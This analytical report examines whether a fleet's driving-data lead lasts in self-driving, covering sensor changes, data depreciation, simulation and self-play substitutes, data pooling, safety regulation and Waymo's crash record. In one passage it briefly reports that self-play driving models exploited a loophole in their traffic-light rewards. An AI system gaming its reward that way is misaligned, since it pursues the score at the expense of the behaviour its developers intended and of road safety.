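Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, measured how much accuracy models lose when the cameras are placed differently than in training. The researchers, several of them at Mercedes-Benz, simulated the same drives with two sets of cameras. One set was placed as on an SUV and the other as on a very small car, half a metre lower and closer together. They trained six models to find nearby objects using one set, then tested them with the other. The average accuracy score fell from about 52 to 32 out of 100, with losses ranging from about 7 to 37 points depending on the model's design.

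*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 camera layouts. Three of its four models almost stopped working when the cameras' field of view changed. A model trained on a mixture of six layouts still scored 38 to 71 percent lower on three other layouts than models trained on those three. The models were small and scored low even on the layouts they were trained on, so a large commercial system might do better.

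Companies can reduce this loss. Embacher and colleagues turned each SUV drive into a three-dimensional scene and generated the images that the small car's cameras would have recorded. Models trained on the converted images lost 7.8 points on the small car instead of 18.5. Nvidia offers a similar method, which engineers can also use to identify the gaps they can fill only by driving the new car. Companies can also transform the new sensor data to suit the old network. But von Stein, Wang and Elbaum (2024), in *Automated Generation of Transformations to Mitigate Sensor Hardware Migration in ADS*, point out that both transformation and retraining are expensive, and that companies often start only after the hardware has changed.

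Tesla had trouble with a camera change in 2023, when it began selling cars with a new computer and cameras, called Hardware 4. Musk said the company had to retrain its next self-driving software from scratch for these cars because their cameras were different, according to Torque News. He also said the new cars would be at least six months behind the old ones, but he attributed that delay to Tesla's focus on the older hardware (Electrek, 2023). But less than a year later, Tesla released version 12.5 for Hardware 4 first and had to do extra work to make it run on the older cars, Electrek reported.

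Retraining a model from scratch doesn't require throwing away the old recordings, and Tesla hasn't said how much of that footage it reused. So this episode doesn't prove that a new camera makes a data lead worthless, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Within a year, Tesla had recovered whatever it lost, helped by the large number of new cars it was selling.

Waymo's change was more drastic. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras instead of 29 and 42 percent fewer sensors overall, according to Electrek, and the cameras are new. Waymo (2024) said that experience from earlier generations "drastically reduces the miles needed" to train and validate the new models, and expected to reach driverless operation in about half the time. Much of the old data evidently remained useful, since Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation 18 months later. But Waymo hasn't said how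 many new miles it needed, and it has an advantage over Tesla because its lidar recordings make it easier to reconstruct a scene and view it from a different position.

Sensor changes should be hardest for suppliers, whose software has to work in many makers' cars. Waabi, a self-driving software company, says each new vehicle has historically required extensive data collection, retraining and validation, though it claims its own system now transfers easily. Wayve needed only 100 hours of data from a new vehicle to improve its system's performance in that vehicle eightfold, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. A system that started out very badly could still drive badly after an eightfold improvement. But if Wayve's figure is roughly right, a supplier has to replace only a tiny part of its archive for each new car.

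### Data that keeps its value

Records of road users' positions and movements should survive a hardware change much better than images do, because a company can extract this information from many kinds of sensor. Baniodeh and colleagues used this kind of data instead of images. In 2022, Woven by Toyota's *Powering Data-Driven Autonomy at Scale with Camera Data* reported that the company's planning software could learn from human driving recorded by a camera device 90 percent cheaper than its previous sensors.

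Much of what driving recordings contain changes slowly. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and a child chasing a ball in 2016 behaved much like one today. Some habits do change. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists fashion and new technologies among the reasons that a model's training data stops matching the road, along with the seasons and ageing sensors. A model trained before electric scooters became common would have had few examples for learning to predict their movements. Seasonal changes are less of a problem, because last winter's recordings become useful again when it snows.

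A data lead also loses value when a company expands to new places. Waymo's recordings from Phoenix remain accurate when it opens in London, but they are less relevant there. According to EVMagz, Wayve's system drove successfully in Japan on its first day and then adapted using small amounts of local data. Japan and Britain both drive on the left, so this move was easier than some, but it still suggests that general driving skill carries over and that a company mainly has to learn local rules and customs. A change in traffic law has a similar effect, because recordings of the old behaviour become wrong for the situation the law covers.

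New model designs can raise or lower depreciation. Hand-drawn labels made for an old model may be useless to its successor, but raw video can be reprocessed and may gain value if the new model learns more from it. The formula above can represent such a gain only if depreciation is negative for a year.

Recordings of rare events probably keep their value longest, and they are the hardest to replace. A fleet that records 15 examples of a rare event each year has 150 after ten years. If examples lose 10 percent of their value each year, those 150 are as useful as 98 new ones, and if they lose half, only 30. A small company benefits greatly from durable examples because it needs years to collect enough of them.

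### When the leader also collects more

In the five-year table, both firms add 100 new units of data a year, but a leader usually has more cars on the road. If it adds 500 units a year while the newcomer adds 100, then after five years it has 7 times as much data with no depreciation and 5.2 times as much with 50 percent annual depreciation. Depreciation eventually erases the head start, but each firm's useful stock settles at its annual additions divided by the depreciation rate, so the leader still has 5 times as much however fast the data ages.

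Valavi and colleagues likewise conclude that when data ages quickly, a competing firm gains by having more users or getting each to use the product more. They warn antitrust authorities that this could concentrate the market. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model is an extreme case, in which data lasts only one period and the leader still wins.

Depreciation can even hurt a small firm that has to meet a minimum safety standard. Suppose meeting the standard takes 400 units of useful data. If data lasts forever, a newcomer adding 100 units a year meets it in four years. If data loses half its value every year, the newcomer's stock can't exceed 200 units, so it will never meet the standard unless it collects data faster or learns more from each unit.

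The leaders' mileage figures suggest that how fast a company collects new data matters more than how much old data it has. At their 2026 rates, Tesla's fleet would take less than a year to drive as many supervised miles as it has driven so far, and Waymo's would take about a year and a half to do the same for driverless miles. Both fleets have grown quickly, so much of their data must be fairly recent. Even if driving data loses its value fast, most of either company's lead would remain for now.

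But a lead in flow lasts only as long as the cars keep supplying data. In the earlier example, the leader adds 500 units a year and the newcomer adds 100. If a carmaker supplying 200 of the leader's units switches to the newcomer after five years, both firms then add 300 a year. Three years later, the leader still has about 3 times as much data if data keeps its full value, but only 1.2 times as much if data loses half its value each year. Tesla is less exposed to this than a supplier such as Wayve or Mobileye because its data comes from cars it sells itself, but it would face the same decline if drivers stopped buying them.

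## Finding out what rivals can use instead

A rival with few cars can still catch up if it can reach similar performance by other means. Companies now train driving software in simulators, build on AI models that learned from internet video, download free driving models and use recordings from other firms' vehicles. These substitutes can already replace a lot of ordinary driving data, especially when a company enters a new country. Nobody has shown that they can replace experience running cars without a driver, and most of the published evidence comes from simulators or from companies' own metrics.

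### Changing recorded drives

One kind of simulator rebuilds a real recording as a three-dimensional scene. Embacher and colleagues used this method to convert camera views, and engineers can also use it to change the car's position in the scene. From one recording of careful driving, a company can make many versions in which the car has drifted towards the kerb and has to recover.

In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They started with about 100,000 real scenes from a public dataset. They shifted the car by up to 20 metres along the road and 2 metres sideways, let the simulated traffic react, and used a rule-based planner to work out how the car should continue. This produced up to 237,000 extra scenes. They then trained four models with and without the simulated scenes, keeping the real data the same. The scores below are out of 100 and combine measures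 such as collisions, staying on the road and making progress.

| How the model chooses a path | Hard test, real data only | Hard test, with simulation | Broad test, real data only | Broad test, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a single path | 24.4 | 30.2 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| Generates several paths | 27.5 | 32.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Scores thousands of paths (smaller model) | 38.3 | 46.9 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
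| Scores thousands of paths (larger model) | 41.9 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

Every model improved, but the hard test may overstate the size of the gain. Its first part uses real recordings, and its second part uses images rendered with the same technique as the simulated training scenes. The models gained 0.8 to 5.3 points on the first part and 5.6 to 7.6 on the second. Some of that difference may come from the models getting used to rendered images, although the second part also starts the car in awkward positions, which the simulated scenes were supposed to teach the models to handle.

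More simulated scenes don't always help. The single-path model started to get worse once it had as many simulated scenes as real ones. Realistic traffic also mattered, since 120,000 scenes in which other cars reacted helped more than 141,000 in which they didn't.

Engineers can also search for dangerous situations instead of shifting the car at random. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) puts safety-critical moments at less than 0.03 percent of real driving time. The paper's method makes a simplified copy of a driving model, looks for traffic movements that cause the copy to fail, and trains the original on those scenes. Each model improved most when trained on scenes generated using its own copy. A rival therefore can't get the full benefit by buying a standard set of dangerous scenes, but it can find its own software's weaknesses without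 waiting to meet them on the road.

### Learning without human examples

In self-play, copies of the same model drive all the cars in a simulator and improve through reinforcement learning. The best-known example is Gigaflow, which learned without recordings of real driving. According to *Pictura* (2026), Gigaflow matched or beat the best systems on three driving benchmarks and could drive on maps it had never seen.

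Gigaflow's model received the exact positions of nearby road users, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, dealt with this in three steps:

1. A small model with exact positions practised in self-play for 25 billion steps.
2. It then taught a larger model that received simple images, in which cars and people appear as boxes.
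3. The researchers adjusted the larger model's image processing so that a real camera image produced the same internal signals as a box image of the same scene.

In a simulator that rebuilds real scenes, the self-play model scored 38.5, while the same model trained by copying human drivers scored 35.7. Adding *SimScale*-style simulated scenes to the human examples raised the copying model's score to 38.1, almost matching self-play. In a simpler design that predicts only one path, self-play led 33.2 to 20.7.

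Self-play did worse than the copying model in the most extreme scenarios, where other cars try to cause a collision, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that the copying model tended to drive fast and outrun the attackers, while the self-play model gave way and often got stuck. In collisions across all the tests, the copying model was travelling at 5.3 metres a second on average and the self-play model at 2.0. So the lower score doesn't necessarily mean self-play was more dangerous.

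This method replaces human examples of how to steer, but it still uses real recordings. The simulator drew its starting scenes from a set of 335,000 recorded scenes and replayed the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists. The third step also needed pairs of real and simulated images. All of this came from public datasets, so a newcomer could get it too. The simple images leave out debris, unusual obstacles and weather, which are some of the things a large fleet is good at finding.

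Self-play can also teach bad habits. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to use Gigaflow's ideas in Tartu, Estonia. The models usually got through junctions without colliding, but they ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the rewards at traffic lights and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. Practising only with copies of itself does little to teach a car how stubborn humans behave. *SPACeR* (2025) tries to fix this by rewarding cars for behaving like a separate model of human driving, but that model has to learn from recordings of people driving.

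### Models trained on internet video and text

A world model generates what happens next in a scene as the car moves through it. Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on many varied videos. Waymo then trained it to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Its engineers can add a tornado, an elephant or a flooded street by describing it in words, and can turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed.

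Waymo has the most driverless miles, yet a spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect". If video from elsewhere can fill gaps in Waymo's data, it can presumably fill gaps in a rival's. But The Decoder points out that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation. A simulated elephant that looks realistic may not move like a real one, and practising with it may not make the car safer.

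*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that training inside Xiaomi's own world model reduced collisions in 1,000 simulated test scenes. Those scenes were apparently simulated with the same model, so a mistake in how it predicts traffic could have affected both the training and the test.

General-purpose models may also help with unusual situations. In Nvidia's *LLM Info*, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, which has no driving fleet, scored 0.502 on reasoning about unusual driving scenes. Nvidia's specialised driving model, trained on about 115,000 hours of driving, scored 0.433. Explaining a scene is easier than driving through it, though, since a car has only a fraction of a second to react.

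### Whether the leader also gets the better simulator

Simulation might only extend the leader's lead, because a simulator has to be fitted to real driving and the company with the most driving would have the best one. Tian and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They repeated their experiment with between 10,000 and 100,000 real scenes, generating simulated scenes from each set in the same proportion. With 10,000 real scenes, simulation raised the hard-test scores of two models by 22.4 and 12.1 percent. The gains were not noticeably smaller with 100,000, so a company with ten times the data would benefit about as much.

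This result applies to simulators that make variations of a company's own recordings, and so multiply the data it already has. Internet video adds similar material to every company's supply, which matters more to a company with little data of its own. Even when simulation helps both firms equally, it can bring the rival up to a fixed safety floor, the access effect described earlier.

Building a useful simulator also seems to take only a modest amount of real driving. *SimScale* and the self-play study both used public recordings, and both got better results than the same models trained only by copying people. The leader probably has a bigger advantage in checking its simulator than in building it. Engineers can easily render a truck facing the wrong way, but they need real logs to learn how often that happens and how nearby drivers respond. Waymo also has far more records of how people behave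 around a car with nobody in the driver's seat, which old dashcam footage can't supply.

### Downloading a trained model

A trained model contains much of what its developer learned from private recordings, so a rival that downloads it can benefit from those recordings without having them. Nvidia's Alpamayo models are the main example. In August 2026 Nvidia released the largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, and extended a commercial-use licence to the whole family.

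These models run in data centres and are too large to install in a car as they are. A company instead uses one to label recordings or propose paths, then trains a smaller model on the output. The company can then adjust the smaller model with its own data. Nvidia expects the first production cars with such models in late 2026 or early 2027, so they have no road record yet.

Nvidia's test results also suggest that better training can replace some data:

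| Model | Hours of driving in training | Average path error | Closed-loop score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 Nano | 80,000 | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 80,000 | 0.92 m | 1.37 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | about 115,000 | 0.91 m | 1.50 |

The closed-loop score nearly doubled between the first two versions with no increase in the hours of driving. The second version was built on a newer general-purpose model and had extra training by reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 2 Super used about 44 percent more driving and is more than three times as large, but its further gain was within the margin of error. Nvidia ran these tests itself and changed several things at once, so the results don't show the effect of more data alone.

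Nvidia shares its models much more freely than its data. It keeps the 115,000 hours private and has released a public dataset of only about 1,700 hours, though these come from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. The dataset's licence expires 12 months after download, Nvidia can revoke it, and users may develop driving systems with the data only if they use Nvidia technology. Nvidia also gives away a simulator and reinforcement learning software, according to its *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Nvidia sells the chips that run driving software, so it benefits when more companies can build that software. A carmaker that uses Nvidia's models, data and tools to avoid depending on Tesla or Waymo could become dependent on Nvidia instead.

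### Entering a new country with little local data

Wayve has published the most about how well driving skill transfers between places. It combines recordings from its own test cars with data from carmakers and other fleets. Its early partners included the supermarket chain Asda and the online grocer Ocado, according to Fortune (2024). EV Magazine reports that Wayve also trains on cheaper, lower-quality driving video.

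When Wayve expanded from Britain to the United States, it collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks. One car could record that much by driving nine hours a day. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the system then drove nearly as well on American city streets and highways as it did in Britain. Training on British, American and German data together also worked better in each country than training on local data alone.

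In Japan, Wayve's system doubled its performance within a month, with local recordings making up only 1 percent of the training data, according to EVMagz. Within three months, Wayve had a single model for all its markets, with 2 percent Japanese data. After further work, performance had reached 3.75 times its starting level in Japan and 2.5 times in Britain. Japanese recordings are unlikely to explain most of the British gain, so Wayve had probably improved the model in other ways too. Perhaps only a factor of 1.5, the ratio of the two multiples, was specific to Japan.

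Wayve's broadest test was a tour of 90 cities in 90 days. The company's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) says one model drove in all of them without retraining. Wayve had no earlier data from 14 percent of the cities and only sparse partner data from another 47 percent. According to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve has since driven in more than 500 cities without tuning the system for each.

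These results are good evidence that a company doesn't need a large fleet in every city before it can drive there, but weak evidence about safety. A person supervised the 10,000 hours of driving on the tour, and Wayve gave no rate of interventions or crashes. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the tour would cover about 200,000 miles, roughly half of what Waymo's cars drive in a day. According to UKTN (2025), the scores from Japan are an internal metric, so they need the same caution as Wayve's eightfold gain on a new vehicle. A carmaker can ask Wayve for the missing numbers in private, as Mercedes-Benz presumably did before signing its contract.

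Wayve says no single partner supplies enough data to train a capable system. Pooling lets these companies compete with a much larger fleet, but Wayve holds the combined dataset.

### Data from another product

A company can also use data from a different business. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* (Bhargava, Dubus and colleagues, 2024) mentions Waze, the navigation app that Google bought in 2013. Waze users report crashes, hazards and closed roads, which could help a self-driving car choose a route or anticipate where its map is out of date. But a report that a lane is closed doesn't show a car how to merge out of it. Data like this can replace some of what a mapping fleet collects, but not the video used to train a driving model. Waymo can also get Waze data more easily than its rivals can, because Google and Waymo have the same parent company.

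Bhargava and colleagues explain why a specialist might share data with a much larger competitor, even for free. In their model, a big firm that dominates one market enters the specialist's market. Data from the specialist's customers would improve the big firm's main product. Once the specialist shares that data, the big firm earns more when the specialist sells more, so the big firm competes less aggressively. Both firms gain, but customers can lose from less competition and less investment in quality.

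In self-driving, sharing is more plausible for map and traffic data than for training video. In the model, the shared data improves the big firm's main product directly and its competing product only indirectly. Training video would directly improve the big firm's competing driving software, so a specialist would have a stronger reason not to share it.

### Engineers who change employers

Engineers take knowledge with them when they change employers, including which approaches failed and how to build a good simulator. *Waymo v. Uber* tested how far a company can benefit from such knowledge. Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving project, left in January 2016 and started the self-driving truck company Otto, which Uber bought that August. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, alleging that he had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving.

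The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its hardware or software. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

The dispute was mainly about lidar designs, so it is poor evidence of what driving recordings are worth. It does show that a company can hire a rival's engineers but may pay heavily if they bring the rival's files with them. Hiring Levandowski also did not make Uber a leader in self-driving. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in a deal announced in December 2020, though the failure had several causes.

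Hiring the leader's engineers probably helps rivals in self-driving, though it doesn't in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. If a better training method can nearly double a driving model's score on the same hours of driving, an engineer who knows how to develop one may make up for a lot of missing data.

### Why companies could share driving data, and what stops them

Sharing data could work well for self-driving because the most useful recordings are a tiny part of the total. Companies could exchange recordings of near-crashes and other rare events while keeping their ordinary driving data private. Many of these recordings stay useful for years, so an exchange wouldn't need the constant stream of fresh data that the court ordered Google to provide in search.

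The leader has little reason to join a data pool, but smaller firms could form one without it. Suppose five firms each have a tenth of the leader's data. With the exponent of 0.3 from the earlier example, each firm's system fails about twice as often as the leader's. If the five pool all their data, and their recordings are equally useful and don't overlap, their systems fail only about 23 percent more often than the leader's.

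Several practical problems get in the way:

- **Sensors.** Different makers' cameras cause the same mismatch as a change of cameras within one company. Records of road users' movements avoid it, but they leave out details such as smoke or a loose load. Converting video with a world model might keep more of them.
- **Privacy.** Recordings show faces, number plates and people's homes. Blurring a face reduces the risk, but it can also hide whether a pedestrian has noticed the car.
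- **Liability.** After a crash, a lawyer could use a shared recording to argue that a company already knew its software had a problem. A company that received the recording and didn't act on it might face the same argument.
- **National limits.** China requires companies to store certain vehicle data inside the country, including outside video that shows faces or number plates, and to pass a security assessment before exporting it.

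National limits restrict the leaders too. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla couldn't take its training video out of China and was using internet videos of Chinese streets instead. Despite its huge fleet, Tesla had to use the same kind of substitute as a newcomer. The rules may also favour Chinese companies, which can train on local recordings without moving them abroad.

### Telling a substitute from a demonstration

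An investor or carmaker can use the following checks. None of the published results above passes all of them.

1. Identify which data the method is supposed to replace. Success with local road signs doesn't show that it can replace rare events or driverless miles.
2. Keep the model fixed. Train it once with the substitute and several times with different amounts of extra real driving, then work out how many real miles the substitute is worth.
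3. Test on real roads, or on recordings that nobody used to build the simulator. *Drive&Gen* (2025) notes that studies generally don't evaluate the realism of synthetic data directly, and instead train on it and report the gains.
4. Ask for failures per mile, the starting level and how often a person intervened. A percentage improvement isn't enough.
5. Look at the results for the most dangerous situations separately.
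6. Give the leader the same substitute and check whether the gap gets smaller.
7. Find out whether the rival can keep using it for as long as its cars are on the road, even if a licence expires or a partner leaves.

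## Asking whether the best system earns more above a safety floor

Airline passengers rarely compare crash rates before they buy a ticket. Every airline has met a regulator's minimum, so passengers compare prices and departure times. If buyers treat self-driving the same way, a system much safer than the law requires will earn its owner little extra, and any data lead behind that safety will be worth little too. This could lead to Evans's first outcome, in which carmakers buy driving software much as they buy anti-lock brakes.

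Riders probably won't pay much for safety above the floor, but insurers, fleet owners and carmakers have stronger reasons to. The argument that the best system earns little extra fails completely if regulators set the floor so high that only one company can reach it.

### How a floor changes prices

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) explains why competing firms avoid offering the same quality. In the model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. All buyers agree on which product is better, but richer buyers will pay more for it. Two firms that choose the same quality undercut each other until neither makes a profit, but if their qualities differ, both make a profit and the firm with the better product makes more.

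An example with illustrative numbers in their formulas shows the effect of a floor. Suppose people's monthly budgets are spread evenly between $100 and $300. The leader's service has a quality of 2, the highest possible, so it doubles the value people get from the money they have left after paying for it. Going without the service has a quality of 1. Production costs nothing in the model, so a price of zero stands for selling at cost.

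| Floor | Rival's quality | Leader's price | Rival's price | Leader's revenue per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25, its most profitable choice | $63 | $20 | $52 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | $42 | $11 | $35 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | $17 | $4 | $14 |
| 2 | 2 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2, and the rival can't reach it | No rival | $75 | None | $56 |

The leader has 83 percent of the customers in each of the first three rows, but raising the floor to 1.8 cuts its price by almost three-quarters. Most of its profit disappears, which an investor would notice but an antitrust official looking only at market shares would not.

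The leader would probably respond to a safety floor by improving its product. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied firms that have to spend more to reach a higher quality. When a floor forces the weaker firm to improve, the leader improves too, to escape the tougher price competition. The quality gap between them still narrows, so prices fall once you adjust for quality. Every customer benefits, including those who would have bought above the floor anyway. Ronnen adds that the case for a floor is stronger for safety products, because they also protect people who didn't buy them.

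These results depend on firms competing on price. A robotaxi company with 500 cars in a city can't serve everyone, however little it charges, so for now it may compete mainly on fleet size. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) found that a mild quality floor makes society worse off overall when firms compete on quantity. Pezzino, an economist at the University of Manchester, got the same result with three domestic firms, even though average quality rose. So a floor is less certain to benefit the public while fleets are small.

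The firm with the better product doesn't always earn more. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) models a market where better products cost more to make and every product has a basic benefit that doesn't depend on quality. As that benefit grows relative to what people will pay for quality, the lower-quality firm gets the larger market share and eventually the larger profit. A ride to the airport provides mostly basic benefit, so a company that uses fewer sensors and only just meets the safety floor could earn more than the safest one.

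Customers also have to be able to tell which product is better. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) shows that when customers can't judge quality before they buy, competition for them can remove the extra profit that makes high quality worth producing. Without a safety floor, a company that knows how to build a safer system may then choose not to build it.

### What regulators require in late 2026

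The safety floor is a number in the table above, but most actual rules don't contain such a number. Some rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Place | How a system gets onto the road | Is there a measurable floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The government authorises it under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Only a general one: at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
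| Countries using UN vehicle rules | A national authority approves it before sale | In part. The 2021 regulation on motorway lane keeping includes tests based on what a skilled driver could avoid. Drafts of wider rules rely on a safety case |
| United States, federal | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Not for how well the system drives |
| California | The company needs state permits for each stage, from testing to paid driverless rides | No maximum crash rate. Officials review the company's evidence |
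| China | The national government approves particular models for pilot schemes, and cities license robotaxis | Mostly testing and case-by-case review |

A careful and competent driver, which is the British standard, should do much better than the average one, because many crashes involve drivers who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) objects to the standard on the grounds that human driving killed more than 40,000 people in the United States in 2023 and injured about 2.4 million, but those totals include many such crashes. Measuring a system against the standard is a harder problem. Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover each year, so nobody can work out their crash rate per mile.

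American federal standards cover the vehicle itself, including its brakes and airbags. Cathy Chase, of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Congress that no federal performance standards exist for self-driving vehicles. By July 2026, according to Changing Lanes, Congress had still not agreed on how to oversee them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, was withdrawing its voluntary oversight programmes. The agency can still order recalls and requires companies to report crashes.

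That leaves the courts to supply much of the incentive for safety above the floor. Templeton argues in *Regulating Robocar Safety* that companies already have a strong reason to be careful, because they have to pay when a mistake in how they built a machine hurts someone. In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) is less confident, because a jury would struggle to decide whether a network's training caused a particular crash, and early lawsuits mostly ended in settlements or dismissals on technical grounds. Fodouop expects that the industry, left to itself, may settle for "good enough" safety, since it can always point out that its cars are better than human drivers.

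### Waymo's safety record

Researchers outside Waymo have confirmed that its cars are already far safer than the average human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. It starts with the crash reports that self-driving companies must file with the federal regulator, which include incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents off public roads, then read each remaining report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

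This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers compared them with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 32% | 25–40% |
| With a known, non-fatal injury | 14 | 19% | 11–32% |
| Waymo hit the car in front | 2 | 9% | 2–37% |
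| Waymo was hit from behind | 13 | 60% | 35–103% |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 119% | 38–369% |

The overall result is strong, but the wide interval for cyclists shows that 50 million miles can establish little about a single kind of crash. Results also varied by city, with Waymo's overall crash rate 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody on board, which reduces injuries without making the driving better.

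Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. Its totals imply about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024. If the human rates are exactly right, the uncertainty from chance alone is roughly 85 to 99 percent for the reduction in serious crashes and 79 to 85 percent for the reduction in injury crashes.

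Waymo and the IIHS researchers both find that Waymo's cars have a little over 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although their counts are very different. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.49. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars do most of their driving. It also counts minor injuries in its own crashes that the IIHS researchers left out.

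A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers looked at eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes of that type and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, many of which brake automatically, it still had 86 percent fewer property-damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. Swiss Re's involvement makes the figures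 easier to believe, because a reinsurer loses money if it misjudges such risks.

Customers can't tell from any of this whether Waymo is safer than Tesla or Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Riders are therefore in the position Kranton describes, unable to pay more for the safest system because they don't know which one it is.

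Publishing the miles would largely solve this. Suppose one system has 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and another has 50 percent fewer. Using Waymo's estimate of the human rate, a standard test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference after each system had driven about 16 million miles. Waymo's fleet took about four weeks to drive that far in the first half of 2026. Detecting the same difference in deaths would take several billion miles per system.

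### What the extra safety is worth to a rider

Now suppose the same two systems cut deaths by 80 and 50 percent. About 1.26 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2023. The first system would lower that rate to about 0.25 and the second to 0.63, which is two and a half times as high.

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13.7 million. It bases this figure mainly on how much more people earn in dangerous jobs. It implies that an average person would pay about $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. The difference between the two systems is then worth

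(0.63 − 0.25) ÷ 100 million × $13.7 million ≈ 5 cents a mile

On a five-mile ride, that comes to 26 cents. Some of the benefit goes to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, who have no say in which robotaxi the rider chooses. If half goes to these others, selfish riders would pay 13 cents more for a system far less likely to kill them. Most people would not notice that difference in the fare.

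Counting injuries makes the gap larger. The federal regulator estimated the total harm from American crashes in 2019, including pain and lost quality of life, at nearly $1.4 trillion, or about 42 cents a mile. If the better system cut that total by 80 percent and the other by 50 percent, the gap would be about 13 cents a mile. This is still small next to the cost of a taxi ride, but it would matter to a company that drives billions of miles a year.

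A higher floor makes the gap smaller. If regulators required at least a 75 percent cut in deaths, the weaker system would have to improve to that level, and the remaining difference in deaths would be worth less than a cent a mile. In this example, the floor removes nearly all of the extra a rider would pay for the better system.

For someone buying a self-driving car rather than hailing one, a benefit of 5 cents a mile adds up to about $7,800 over 150,000 miles, or $3,900 if half the benefit goes to others. That is enough to affect which car someone buys, if they know about it. Crash-test stars already show car buyers small differences in risk, and Templeton notes that some markets demand them. A similar rating for driving software would help the maker of the safest system charge more.

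We have little direct evidence on how much more riders would pay for the safer of two licensed robotaxis. The official value of a life is an average across ordinary risks, and people may react differently to being driven by a machine. A nervous rider might pay several dollars more for the company with the best reputation, while another might assume that any service with a permit is safe, as airline passengers do.

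### Comfort, insurance and liability

Riders notice speed and comfort on every trip but may never experience a crash. If a rider values an hour at $20, arriving a minute earlier is worth 33 cents, more than the 26-cent safety benefit on the five-mile ride. A system could also win customers by braking more gently, stopping closer to the door or serving the airport. More driving data could help with all of these, so a data leader might still earn more after everyone has met the safety floor. But most of these improvements come from ordinary driving, where the learning curves flatten early and rivals have good substitutes for a large fleet.

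Insurance can make a safer fleet cheaper to run. Suppose cover for injuring other people costs 10 cents a mile for a human-driven taxi and falls in proportion to claims. It would then cost 2 cents a mile for a system with 80% fewer claims and 5 cents for one with 50% fewer. Over a billion miles a year, the owner of the safer fleet would spend $30 million less than the owner of the other, even if passengers didn't care about the difference in safety. The owner could keep that money or use it to cut fares, so extra safety can help a company compete on price.

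A long record also makes insurance cheaper. Insurers usually base a new customer's price on general experience and give more weight to the customer's own record as it grows, a method called credibility weighting. An equally safe newcomer would pay more at first because it had driven fewer miles.

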